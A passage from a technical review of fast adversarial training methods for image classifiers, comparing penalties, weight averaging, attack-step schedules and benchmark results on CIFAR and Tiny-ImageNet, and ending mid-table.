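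This may also explain why NuAT has trouble with many classes. *SORA* reports that the usual strength, λ = 4, works for about ten classes, but with more, training fails unless λ is reduced to 1. For a fixed sum of squares, the norm can grow with the square root of the number of directions, which can't exceed the number of classes. So going from 10 to 100 classes can raise the penalty by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. The best strength Pan found for a similar penalty fell by the same factor, from 4 on CIFAR-10 to 1.25 on CIFAR-100, though such close agreement is probably luck.

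Neither penalty reliably prevents collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that GAT and NuAT both collapsed at larger budgets with their own starting noise, but not when the same penalties were added to N-FGSM. The collapse was visible in NuAT's clean accuracy, which rose from 71.1% at 10/255 to 80.1% at 16/255. With N-FGSM, it fell to 52.8%, as expected when training gets harder.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GAT and NuAT take about 1.5 times as long as FGSM-RS because of the extra output computations. Using the penalty in the attack may not be worth the added time. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that methods with a penalty only in the weight update train faster than those that also use it in the attack, do better under PGD and do about as well under AutoAttack.

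#### AAER: penalizing attacks that backfire

Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, apply the penalty to images for which the attack step lowers the loss compared with the random starting point. They call the resulting adversarial examples abnormal. In an FGSM-RS run at 16/255, a few abnormal examples existed well before the collapse. During the collapse, robust accuracy fell almost to zero within 18 minibatches, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

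Leaving these examples out of training delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Lin and colleagues therefore keep them and add a penalty, AAER:

$$\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2\, D + \lambda_3 \max(V_{\text{abnormal}} - V_{\text{normal}},\, 0)\Big)$$

Here n is the number of abnormal examples in a minibatch of m, and D is the average amount by which the attack lowered their loss. V is the average squared change that the attack step causes in the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The penalty grows quickly as the number of abnormal examples rises. With 4 abnormal examples out of 128, the factor in front is 0.03, and with 64 it is 0.5.

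Only the logit part prevents collapse. Training with just the loss part or just the count left robust accuracy at zero. The count has little effect by itself because it changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient. The logit part alone gave 9.77% robust and 13.61% clean accuracy, close to guessing, because it was always applied at full strength. Adding the count raised these to 23.29% and 56.65%, and adding the loss part then raised clean accuracy to 64.56%.

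The next table shows Lin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. RS-AAER adds the penalty to FGSM-RS, and N-AAER adds it to N-FGSM.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 46.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| RS-AAER | 46.14% | 23.87% | 10.62% | 11.2 |
| N-FGSM | 47.91% | 27.14% | 8.30% | 11.0 |
| N-AAER | 48.31% | 28.20% | 12.97% | 11.2 |
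| GradAlign | 47.77% | 27.90% | 11.53% | 36.1 |
| PGD-2 | 45.27% | 24.32% | 11.24% | 16.4 |
| PGD-10 (PGD-20 at 32/255) | 50.67% | 29.34% | 16.10% | 59.1 |

AAER prevents catastrophic overfitting in FGSM-RS and adds 2% to training time. But N-FGSM without any penalty is more robust than FGSM-RS with AAER at 8/255 and 16/255, and adding AAER to N-FGSM gains only about a point at 16/255. Lin and colleagues also chose different values of λ₂ and λ₃ for nearly every budget and dataset, with λ₂ ranging from 1.5 to 8.5. Without that tuning, AAER transfers poorly to other settings. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM with AAER averaged 8.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, compared with 18.79% for N-FGSM alone.

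#### A quadratic upper bound

GAT, NuAT and AAER all start from an observation about what goes wrong. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, instead derive their penalty from the loss itself. Cross-entropy is a smooth function of the logits f, and its second derivative in any direction is at most ½. The loss on an attacked image therefore can't exceed

$$L(f(x)) + \Delta f \cdot (p - y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|\Delta f\|_2^2, \qquad \Delta f = f(x+\delta)-f(x)$$

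where p is the vector of predicted probabilities for the clean image and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. You and Lee train on this bound in place of the adversarial loss. The first term rewards clean accuracy, the second penalizes logit changes that favour wrong classes, and the third penalizes any logit change at all. No double backpropagation is necessary because p − y, the gradient with respect to the logits, is a simple subtraction.

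With two classes and logits (1, 0), where the first class is correct, the clean loss is 0.313 and p is (0.731, 0.269). If an attack moves the logits to (0, 0), the second term is 0.269 and the third is 0.25. Adding these to the clean loss gives a bound of 0.832. The actual loss is 0.693, so the network trains as if the attack were somewhat stronger than it is.

You and Lee added the bound to several methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

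| Training | Clean | Clean, with bound | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 71.13% | 43.34% | 38.48% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 80.76% | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| GradAlign | 82.93% | 79.75% | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48% | 80.45% | 48.41% | 48.35% |
| PGD-10 | 81.53% | 80.24% | 48.33% | 49.91% |

The bound adds one to two points to N-FGSM, GradAlign and PGD-10. It adds nothing to FGSM-PGI, which already penalizes changes in the outputs, so the output penalty probably accounts for most of the gain. A second version starts with the bound and shifts linearly to the ordinary adversarial loss by the end of training. It usually gives higher clean accuracy but less robustness.

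FGSM-RS got much worse. You and Lee suggest that its perturbations are so poor that smoothing the loss around them does harm. A simpler explanation is that the run collapsed. You and Lee keep the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, and its 71% clean accuracy matches what Wong and colleagues got when they stopped failing runs early. The bound wouldn't prevent a collapse, because it limits the loss only at the perturbation the attack found. A low bound is little evidence of robustness if the attack has stopped finding harmful perturbations.

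### Keeping training steady over time

FGSM-RS-CS, which Mengnan Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, penalizes large changes in the loss from one epoch to the next, because a sudden change often accompanies a collapse. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, this raised FGSM-RS's accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.09 ± 5.33% to 48.64 ± 0.38%, with no measurable increase in training time. The smaller standard deviation suggests that the penalty prevented failures. This is hard to reconcile with Pan's view that the training loss barely reflects a collapse, although his evidence comes from moving between two sets of weights rather than following the loss over time.

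FGSM-PCO, from 2024, starts from a two-level formulation of adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)\big), \qquad \delta^*(\theta) \in \arg\min_{\delta} L_{\text{attack}}(\theta, \delta)$$

In the usual min-max problem, the attack loss is the training loss with a minus sign. The two-level version allows the two losses to differ and treats the perturbation as a function of the weights. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) had used the same formulation for its Fast-BAT method. In this view, a collapse occurs when the attack no longer solves the lower-level problem. FGSM-PCO tries to prevent this by mixing new adversarial examples with earlier ones, in proportions that depend on how well they work against the current network.

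In Pan and Yao's tests, FGSM-PCO reached 48.52% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it reached only 11.24%, below the 14.87% of plain FGSM training, and its clean accuracy was suspiciously high at 59.67%.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging changes neither the attack nor the loss. After each update, the program moves a second copy of the weights slightly towards the current ones:

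$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{w} + (1-\tau)\,w$$

It keeps the averaged network at the end. Pan and Yao use τ = 0.9995, which averages the weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates, or five epochs on CIFAR-10. Averaging requires one extra copy of the weights and a little arithmetic.

Weight averaging raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%, while training time rose by 1% and clean accuracy fell from 85.35% to 82.36%. Few of the penalties above improve robustness as much. The runs with and without averaging both kept their best checkpoint, so averaging must do more than prevent a decline late in training.

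Averaging a network's weights makes its batch normalization statistics outdated, because those means and variances were computed with different weights. Pan found that averaged networks with outdated statistics did no better than guessing. He recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images before evaluating the networks.

In single-step training, the weight average also serves as a backup, because it changes too slowly to follow a sudden collapse in robustness. When the current network loses robustness during training, Pan's method replaces the network's weights with the average and continues from there.

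#### When to reset

The rule uses a check at the end of each epoch:

1. Attack 1,000 held-out images with PGD-10 and record the current network's robust accuracy.
2. Subtract it from the best value so far.
3. If the gap is more than 8 points, copy the averaged weights into the network. Skip this if the last reset was less than three epochs ago or if there have already been five.

The three-epoch wait is necessary because the averaged network usually starts below the earlier best. Without the wait, that gap would immediately trigger another reset. The limit of five stops the program from resetting endlessly to an average that is getting worse.

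Pan chose 8 points because the gap never exceeded 6.5 in 600 epochs of healthy training and was at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of every collapse he saw. A threshold that is slightly too high can ruin the run. One seed reached 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack with a threshold of 8. With a threshold of 10, the same seed reset one epoch later, after the collapse had damaged the average, and ended at 7.94%. Lower thresholds are safer. A threshold of 3 caused several unnecessary resets, but the three runs still reached 49.90% to 50.54%.

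#### The loss underneath

The reset needs an average that stays robust, so Pan combines it with a loss that has two output penalties:

$$L(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

Here $z_c$ and $z_a$ are an image's clean and adversarial logits, and $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ stack them for a minibatch of B images. Both γ and m grow during training. The nuclear norm comes from NuAT, and the squared distance resembles the penalties in GAT and FGSM-PGI. The attack first shifts each pixel by plus or minus half the budget, then takes a full-budget step and clips the result.

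Each update needs three forward passes: one at the attack's starting point, one on the clean image and one on the adversarial image. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

Pan argues that the clean pass is essential because a penalty measured from the attack's starting point would encourage gradient masking. His own results are less clear. With one seed, a version without the clean pass reached 49.85%, compared with 50.19% for the full method, but a version with stronger penalties and no clean pass failed on all three seeds.

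#### Results and limits

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, four runs with the reset rule averaged 50.45 ± 0.20% under AutoAttack, and none collapsed. Without the rule, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5%, while the other two reached about 50.7%. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% in about twice the time.

The resets explain less of this than one would think from the totals. Only one of the four runs used any, and Pan gives the number as both three and four. Without the rule, the runs with seeds 1 and 2 collapsed. With it, seed 2 needed resets and recovered, but seed 1 reached 50.40% without any. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run can change its random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse. The rule couldn't have saved the original seed 1 run, because its collapse didn't show on the validation images.

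Control runs provide better evidence. Resetting seed 2 to the average at epoch 18, just before its collapse and without any detection, also rescued it (49.99%), so the reset itself helps. But in another control, training collapsed five times in 31 epochs, used up its resets and ended at 7.54%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

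On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the method reached 27.15% and 20.47%, ahead of every single-step method in the benchmark and of PGD training with weight averaging (26.90% and 19.77%). No resets occurred on either dataset, so these results measure the loss alone. Pan took all the baselines from the published benchmark runs, but he tuned his own penalties for each dataset, comparing settings by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Some of the 0.25-point lead over PGD on CIFAR-100 may come from that tuning.

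On plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too, the rule gave only 38.34%, about the same as keeping the best averaged checkpoint (37.28%). Without a limit, it reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. The rule also needs a PGD attack on validation images after every epoch. Pan doesn't count this as extra computation because the benchmark already runs one to choose checkpoints. Otherwise, ten attack steps on 1,000 images add about a tenth to the computation for an epoch of two-pass training on CIFAR-10.

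## Varying the number of attack steps during training

Wider noise, penalties and weight resets are all meant to keep a single attack step effective. A simpler remedy is to take a second step. Some methods go further and vary the number of steps, taking more late in training or on the images that need them most, so their computation per update has to be averaged. For example, if a network trains with a one-step attack for half its epochs and a seven-step attack for the other half, each update takes two passes in the first half and eight in the second, for an average of five. Constant PGD-7 takes eight passes per update, so the schedule uses 37.5% less computation.

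### Two and three steps

PGD-2 needs three passes per update, one more than FGSM. The extra pass supplies a new gradient, which lets the attack change direction. On the bent two-pixel loss, a full FGSM step leaves the loss at 1.0. Two steps of 0.05 raise it to 1.1, because the second step reverses direction on the first pixel. Three steps of 0.033 raise it to 1.156, almost exactly the maximum. A network can make a multi-step attack harmless only by bending its loss to misdirect the later steps too, which is presumably harder than misdirecting a single step.

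*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 using TRADES with different numbers of attack steps. With the single-step attack from FGSM-RS, the network had 4.48% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Most of the gain came from adding a second step, which raised robust accuracy to 50.56%. Three steps gave 53.52% and ten gave 56.61%.

A second attack step helps less where single-step training already works, and it seems to improve stability more reliably than robustness. In *SORA*'s tests, PGD-2 was about as robust as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 but far more robust on the PathMNIST tissue images, where FGSM-RS failed.

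PGD-2 also depends on its step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got their best results with two steps of ε/2, half the perturbation budget, starting from the unmodified image. Taking the same steps from a random start lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.43% to 45.06%, and increasing the step size to ε recovered most of the loss. A pixel that starts at one edge of the budget is 2ε from the other edge, and two steps of ε/2 cover only half that distance.

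Small steps may explain why earlier papers reported such poor results for few-step training. The PGD-3 baseline in the YOPO paper was about 16 points less robust than this PGD-2, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect its step size was the cause. If the baseline used steps of 2/255, as YOPO did, its three steps could change a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255.

Training with two attack steps can still collapse. PGD-2 often collapses on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. On SVHN at 12/255, it averaged 14.30 ± 13.34%, compared with 38.32 ± 0.38% for PGD-10.

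### Schedules that grow with training

#### Curriculum adversarial training

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) starts with ordinary training and adds one attack step at a time. In lesson k, the attack takes k steps of size ε/k from the unmodified image. When accuracy on held-out images hasn't improved for ten epochs, the program restores the best weights and begins the next lesson. On CIFAR-10, the lessons run from zero steps to seven. If they were all equally long, the average update would take 4.5 passes. But each of the eight lessons lasts at least ten epochs, and this long schedule offsets part of the saving.

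Each minibatch also mixes examples from every lesson so far, because networks tended to forget the weaker attacks. At test time, the method rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels. Cai and colleagues report that the full method reaches 69.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.18% for constant PGD-7. They count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in a collection that includes PGD with up to 100 steps.

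Their own ablation shows where the gain comes from:

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Constant PGD-7 | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Curriculum | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Mixed minibatches | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Curriculum and mixed minibatches | 1.20% | 69.27% |

Without rounding, the curriculum makes the network less robust than constant PGD-7, and adding mixed minibatches leaves it with almost no robustness. The jump from 1.20% to 69.27% through rounding alone strongly suggests gradient masking, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which is enough to stop a gradient-based attack. The paper predates AutoAttack, which would probably reduce the 69.27% substantially.

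The network with 1.20% had 73.05% accuracy against all PGD attacks of up to seven steps, so it had learned to withstand the attacks it trained on but not stronger ones. Constant PGD-10 training on SVHN produced a similar failure, with one network reaching 88% accuracy under PGD-10 but 9% under PGD-50. Multi-step training can evidently also overfit to the attack it uses, at least when the attack always starts from the unmodified image.

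#### A convergence criterion

The number of steps is a rough guide to an attack's strength, because extra steps can overshoot. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure directly how close an attack is to finished:

$$c = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \delta \cdot g$$

Here g is the gradient at the perturbed image x + δ, and c is how much more the loss would rise if its slope stayed the same and the attack moved to the best corner of the budget. At a local maximum, c is zero. On the bent two-pixel loss, c is 0.4 at the unmodified image, 1.0 after a full FGSM step, which overshoots, and 0.15 after four PGD steps of 0.025.

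Wang and colleagues found that attacks converged most easily early in training, and they suspected that the network was overfitting to strong examples then. To test this, they replaced PGD-10 with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. This lowered the average from 11 passes to 9.5, and the final network was more robust.

Their full method attacks each image until c falls below a threshold or the attack has taken ten steps. The threshold starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at epoch 100. At epoch 50 it is 0.25, so an attack on the bent loss would stop after one step of 0.025, where c is 0.15. After epoch 100, nearly every attack takes all ten steps.

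On a Wide ResNet, this gave 85.03% clean accuracy and 48.70% under PGD-20, against 87.3% and 45.8% for the PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, the lead shrank to half a point (47.27% against 46.8%). The smaller lead is probably the better guide to results under AutoAttack, which didn't exist yet but has a component that also uses score gaps. Wang and colleagues retested Cai and colleagues' curriculum on this network. It matched constant PGD-7 under PGD-20 (46.06%) but was 4.5 points worse under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

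The convergence criterion doesn't seem to shorten training, although *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, says that curriculum methods do because they vary the number of PGD steps. In a later timing test, training with the criterion took 13% longer than with constant PGD-10. The published algorithm keeps computing gradients for a minibatch until every image in it has met the threshold, so a few slow images can prolong the computation for the whole minibatch.

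#### Amata

Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, ran that test. Their own method fixes the number of steps for each epoch in advance, so all the images in a minibatch finish together:

$$K_t = K_{\min} + (K_{\max}-K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

T is the total number of epochs and τ is the total distance the attack can travel. On CIFAR-10, K rises from 2 to 10 and τ is 20/255, so the attack begins with two steps of 10/255 and ends with ten steps of 2/255. The attack averages about six steps, or seven passes, compared with 11 passes for PGD-10.

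Ye and colleagues motivate the rising schedule with a loss that has one weight θ and one input x:

$$\ell(\theta, x) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}$$

The attacker's best input is x = θ, and the best weight against that attacker is θ = 0. As training moves θ towards zero, the peak in x gets sharper and the ideal attack step gets shorter, so covering the same distance takes more steps. If θ starts at 2, the ideal number of steps grows fivefold over training. In plots, the loss around real images also became steeper during training, although this only weakly supports any particular schedule.

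The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results on a PreAct ResNet-18. It includes friendly adversarial training, which stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 90.16% | 31.70% | 13.36% | 6,913 |
| PGD-10 | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 23,108 |
| Convergence criterion | 85.29% | 47.75% | 47.70% | 26,127 |
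| Friendly | 89.30% | 41.34% | 41.16% | 14,586 |
| Amata | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 14,309 |

Amata matches PGD-10 in 62% of the training time, close to the 64% expected from counting passes. The abstract's figure of a third to a half better fits the time needed to bring robust accuracy above 45%, which was 3,045 seconds for Amata and 6,944 for PGD-10, a ratio of 44%.

This comparison doesn't show whether a constant attack of about six steps would have done as well. PGD-2 is the only constant attack in the table that takes less compute, and its results are so far below Andriushchenko and Flammarion's that its steps were probably too short. The comparison also doesn't include AutoAttack, and the Carlini–Wagner attack was weaker than PGD-20 against two of the five networks.

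A test on MNIST compares schedules with more similar training times. Raising the number of attack steps K from 5 to 40 during training gave 91.47% robust accuracy in 698 seconds. Constant PGD-20 reached 85.23% in 567 seconds, and constant PGD-40 reached 90.56% in 1,086 seconds. Using fewer steps early and more later therefore improved robust accuracy at roughly equal training time.

The schedule also works with other methods of reducing training time. On ImageNet, combining it with free adversarial training and raising m from 2 to 4 during training cut the time to reach 30% robust accuracy from 1,318 minutes to 948. The final network's robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.3 percentage points lower.

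#### Rising budgets

A schedule can also raise the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion increased it from zero over the first five of 15 epochs on SVHN, to stop networks from predicting the same class for every image. In their 2024 survey, Zhao and colleagues describe a method that trains on small perturbations first and then fine-tunes on larger ones. Either schedule would save passes only if training also used fewer steps while the budget was small, when a single step is usually enough.

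### Decisions for each image

#### Stopping at the first mistake

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training. It runs PGD on each image but stops early once the network misclassifies it, so the training examples lie near the decision boundary instead of far beyond it. PGD takes very few steps on images the network already misclassifies and the maximum number on images it continues to classify correctly. The average number of steps therefore rises as the network becomes more robust, without a hand-designed schedule.

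The paper reports better results for friendly training than for standard PGD training, Cai and colleagues' curriculum and the convergence criterion. In Ye and colleagues' table, however, friendly training has about four points higher clean accuracy than PGD-10 but six points lower accuracy under PGD-20. They suggest that examples so close to the boundary have too small a loss for the network to learn much from them. Friendly training took 63% of PGD-10's time, or about seven passes per update, which is as much time as Amata took.

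#### More steps near the boundary

BulletTrain, a method by Hua and colleagues, sorts images into three groups. Outliers are images the network misclassifies even without an attack. Boundary images are those it misclassifies only under attack, and robust images are those it classifies correctly either way.

Hua and colleagues tested which group matters by training on MNIST with a seven-step attack and withholding the attack from one group at a time. Attacking all groups gave 90.6% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy never exceeded 40% without attacks on boundary images, but reached 89.2% without attacks on robust images. Withholding attacks from outliers raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point.

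That experiment used a ten-step attack to sort the images, which would defeat the purpose in practice. BulletTrain guesses from the clean image instead, using the variance of the predicted probabilities. With ten classes, a confident prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a variance of 0.073. A prediction of 46% and 6% has a variance of 0.014, which suggests an image near the boundary. For each minibatch, the program does the following:

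1. Give zero attack steps to the images that the network misclassifies.
2. Rank the rest by variance and treat the most confident as robust. Their share of the minibatch is 0.8 times a running average of recent robust accuracy.
3. Give two steps to the images treated as robust and ten steps to the others.

In the CIFAR-10 run with TRADES, 28% of images counted as boundary images, 54% as robust and 18% as outliers. The average update therefore took

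$$0.28 \times 10 + 0.54 \times 2 + 0.18 \times 0 + 1 \approx 4.9$$

passes, compared with 11 for ten steps on every image. Training was 2.2 times as fast, down from 44.8 hours to about 20. Unlike the methods above, BulletTrain was also tested against constant attacks of similar cost:

| Attack steps | Passes | Clean | PGD-20 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for every image | 3.0 | 85.43% | 50.56% | 3.0× |
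| BulletTrain, up to 3 | 3.0 | 86.66% | 55.93% | 3.0× |
| 3 for every image | 4.0 | 84.47% | 53.52% | 2.5× |
| BulletTrain, up to 5 | 3.7 | 85.89% | 56.17% | 2.7× |
| 5 for every image | 6.0 | 84.12% | 54.45% | 1.8× |
| BulletTrain, up to 10 | 4.9 | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2× |
| 10 for every image | 11.0 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1.0× |

At three passes, BulletTrain leads by more than five points. Part of that lead may be due to a weak baseline, since two-step training from a random start is very sensitive to its step size. But BulletTrain at three passes also beats a constant five-step attack that uses twice as much compute, which step size alone would not easily explain.

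The strongest test Hua and colleagues ran was PGD-1000 with five restarts; they did not run AutoAttack. Under PGD-1000, TRADES had 54.49% accuracy when trained with the full attack and 54.41% when trained with BulletTrain. This rules out a weakness that would appear with more attack steps, but not one that would appear with a different loss. The method also worked with MART, a variant of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on misclassified images. It raised MART's accuracy under PGD-20 from 57.39% to 58.74% and made training 1.9 times as fast.

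### Switching to PGD when training collapses

Single-step training often works for many epochs before it collapses, so training could delay the longer attack until it is needed. Zhao and colleagues' survey describes a hybrid method that starts with FGSM and shifts to stronger attacks such as PGD to limit catastrophic overfitting.

The saving depends on when the switch happens. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, the collapse came around epoch 23. In a 30-epoch schedule, switching to PGD-7 at that point and staying with it would average

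$$\frac{23 \times 2 + 7 \times 8}{30} = 3.4$$

passes per update, slightly more than constant PGD-2. A collapse at epoch 3 would raise the average to 7.4, leaving almost no saving over constant PGD-7. If one epoch of PGD-7 were enough to repair the network, the average would be only 2.2, but collapses tend to recur.

Recent work mainly changes how a program would decide when to switch to PGD training. Checking one minibatch with PGD after each epoch takes little compute, but a collapse can begin and end within an epoch. According to *SORA* (2026), most single-step methods can't recover afterwards, and multi-step recovery takes a lot of compute. Its PertAlign signal fell about 50 batches before the collapse became visible, so it could trigger the switch in time with almost no extra computation. *SORA* adapts the length of a single step instead of switching, and Pan's 2026 method resets weights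 and uses no PGD training.

### Attacking only some of the images

Zhao and colleagues also describe two methods that leave part of the training set unattacked. One, by Yoo and colleagues, replaces a random share q of the clean images with adversarial ones in each epoch. With a K-step attack, an update takes 1 + qK passes on average, or 3.1 for PGD-7 on 30% of the images.

The other, adversarial coreset selection by Dolatabadi and colleagues, chooses the images deliberately. A greedy algorithm looks for a small subset S and weights γ that keep this difference small:

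$$\Big\|\sum_{i} g_i - \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j\, g_j\Big\|$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of image i's loss with respect to the network's parameters. If four images have the gradients (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), then one image of each kind, each with a weight of 2, gives exactly the same gradient sum as all four.

Training with PGD-7 on half the images takes four passes per image, averaged over the full dataset, instead of eight. But the subset should be chosen using the gradients of the attacked images, and computing those exactly would require attacking the whole dataset first, which takes eight passes per image. Doing this every epoch would bring the total to 12, more than ordinary PGD-7 training. If it were done every tenth epoch, it would add an average of only 0.8, but the subset would be up to ten epochs out of date. BulletTrain avoids this problem by sorting the images again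 in every minibatch, using predictions that TRADES needs anyway.

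## Comparing the methods at equal cost

Most of the methods so far come from papers in which they beat their predecessors. These results are hard to combine, because each group chose its own network, schedule and baseline. A comparison at equal cost also needs a definition of cost. The computation behind a trained network is roughly

$$C = R \times E \times p \times t$$

where R is the number of training runs (including those someone discards while searching for good settings), E is the number of epochs, p is the number of passes per image in each epoch, and t is the time for one pass over the training set. Research on fast adversarial training mostly tries to reduce p, but the other factors can easily cancel the saving. One 30-epoch run of PGD-10 takes 330 passes per image. One 100-epoch run of N-FGSM takes 200, and four such runs to choose the noise and step size take 800.

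Research groups also differ in what they hold equal when they compare methods. Wong and colleagues set a target for robust accuracy and compared the time each method took to reach it. Hua and colleagues compared BulletTrain with constant attacks that used about as many passes. In the FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao gave nearly all methods the same number of epochs and reported both robustness and time, so slower methods got more computation.

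### What has to stay the same

Small differences in architecture can determine whether a method works. ResNet-18 and PreAct ResNet-18 differ mainly in the order of operations inside each block. In *SORA*'s tests on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS reached 42.48 ± 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack on PreAct ResNet-18 but 14.15 ± 20.01% on ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 result is consistent with one run near 42% and two runs at zero.

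The choice of final checkpoint matters as much. Plain FGSM training on ResNet-18 has 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack in *SORA* and 37.28% in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which keeps each run's best checkpoint, usually one from before the collapse. The benchmark's figure applies to someone who checks the model after every epoch, while *SORA*'s applies to someone who trains to the end without checking.

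A long schedule can make the baseline both slower and worse. *SORA* used the short schedule of Wong and colleagues, and its PGD-10 baseline reached 46.46% on ResNet-18. In Pan and Yao's 100-epoch runs, PGD without weight averaging reached 44.33%, though other settings also differed. The YOPO comparison had the same problem with its 105-epoch baseline.

Counting passes instead of measuring time avoids differences in hardware, but methods with similar counts can take different amounts of time. *SORA* lists two forward and two backward passes for both MultiGrad and FGSM-RS, but MultiGrad took nearly twice as long in Golgooni and colleagues' tests. It lists three forward and two backward passes for GradAlign, only one more than for FGSM-RS, but GradAlign took three times as long as FGSM-RS in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

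Tuning is the part of a method's compute that papers most often leave out. *SORA* tried several settings of existing methods on the PathMNIST tissue images. GradAlign reached at most 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10 across five penalty strengths. Six of the ten AAER settings produced a network that gave every image the same label. ELLE worked on PathMNIST and CIFAR-10, but its best penalty strength was 16,000 on the first and 1,000 on the second.

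By Pan and Yao's timings, one PGD run takes about as long as 3.6 runs of N-FGSM, so trying four N-FGSM settings takes longer than training once with PGD. *SORA* likewise argues that if a single-step method needs many runs, one might as well use a multi-step method. But multi-step methods can need tuning too. On PathMNIST, two of the four convolutional networks trained with TRADES gave every image the same label.

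### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao's April 2026 benchmark covers 19 low-compute methods and two versions of PGD training. Every method trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. All runs last 100 epochs and use minibatches of 128, the same learning-rate schedule and the same random crops and flips. No method may use extra or synthetic images. Each result is an average over three seeds.

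The next table shows selected results on CIFAR-10, in order of training time:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 1.95 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 1.39 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 1.40 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 1.40 |
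| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 2.54 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 2.01 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 1.30 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 |

The first four methods took almost the same time, so they can be compared directly. Free training has a slightly higher average than FGSM-RS, but the spread of FGSM-RS is consistent with two runs near 46% and one near 37%. In that case, FGSM-RS would usually be better than free training but occasionally much worse. N-FGSM and FGSM-RS-CS are more robust than either and vary little between seeds. GradAlign is not clearly better than N-FGSM and takes nearly three times as long.

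Pan and Yao also identify the methods on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other method beats in both time and accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, these are FGSM-RS-CS, FGSM-UAP, LIET, NuAT and PGD with averaged weights. The most robust of these is less than two points more accurate under AutoAttack than the fastest, and takes almost four times as long.

Small differences in time probably mean little. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images at the same size, but LIET took 2,605 seconds on one and 2,344 on the other. N-FGSM with the AAER penalty was faster than N-FGSM alone on both datasets, although the penalty adds computation. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain FGSM is on the frontier only because it finished 19 seconds before FGSM-RS in a run of more than two hours.

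### Harder datasets change the ranking

The same methods give these results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet:

| Training | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
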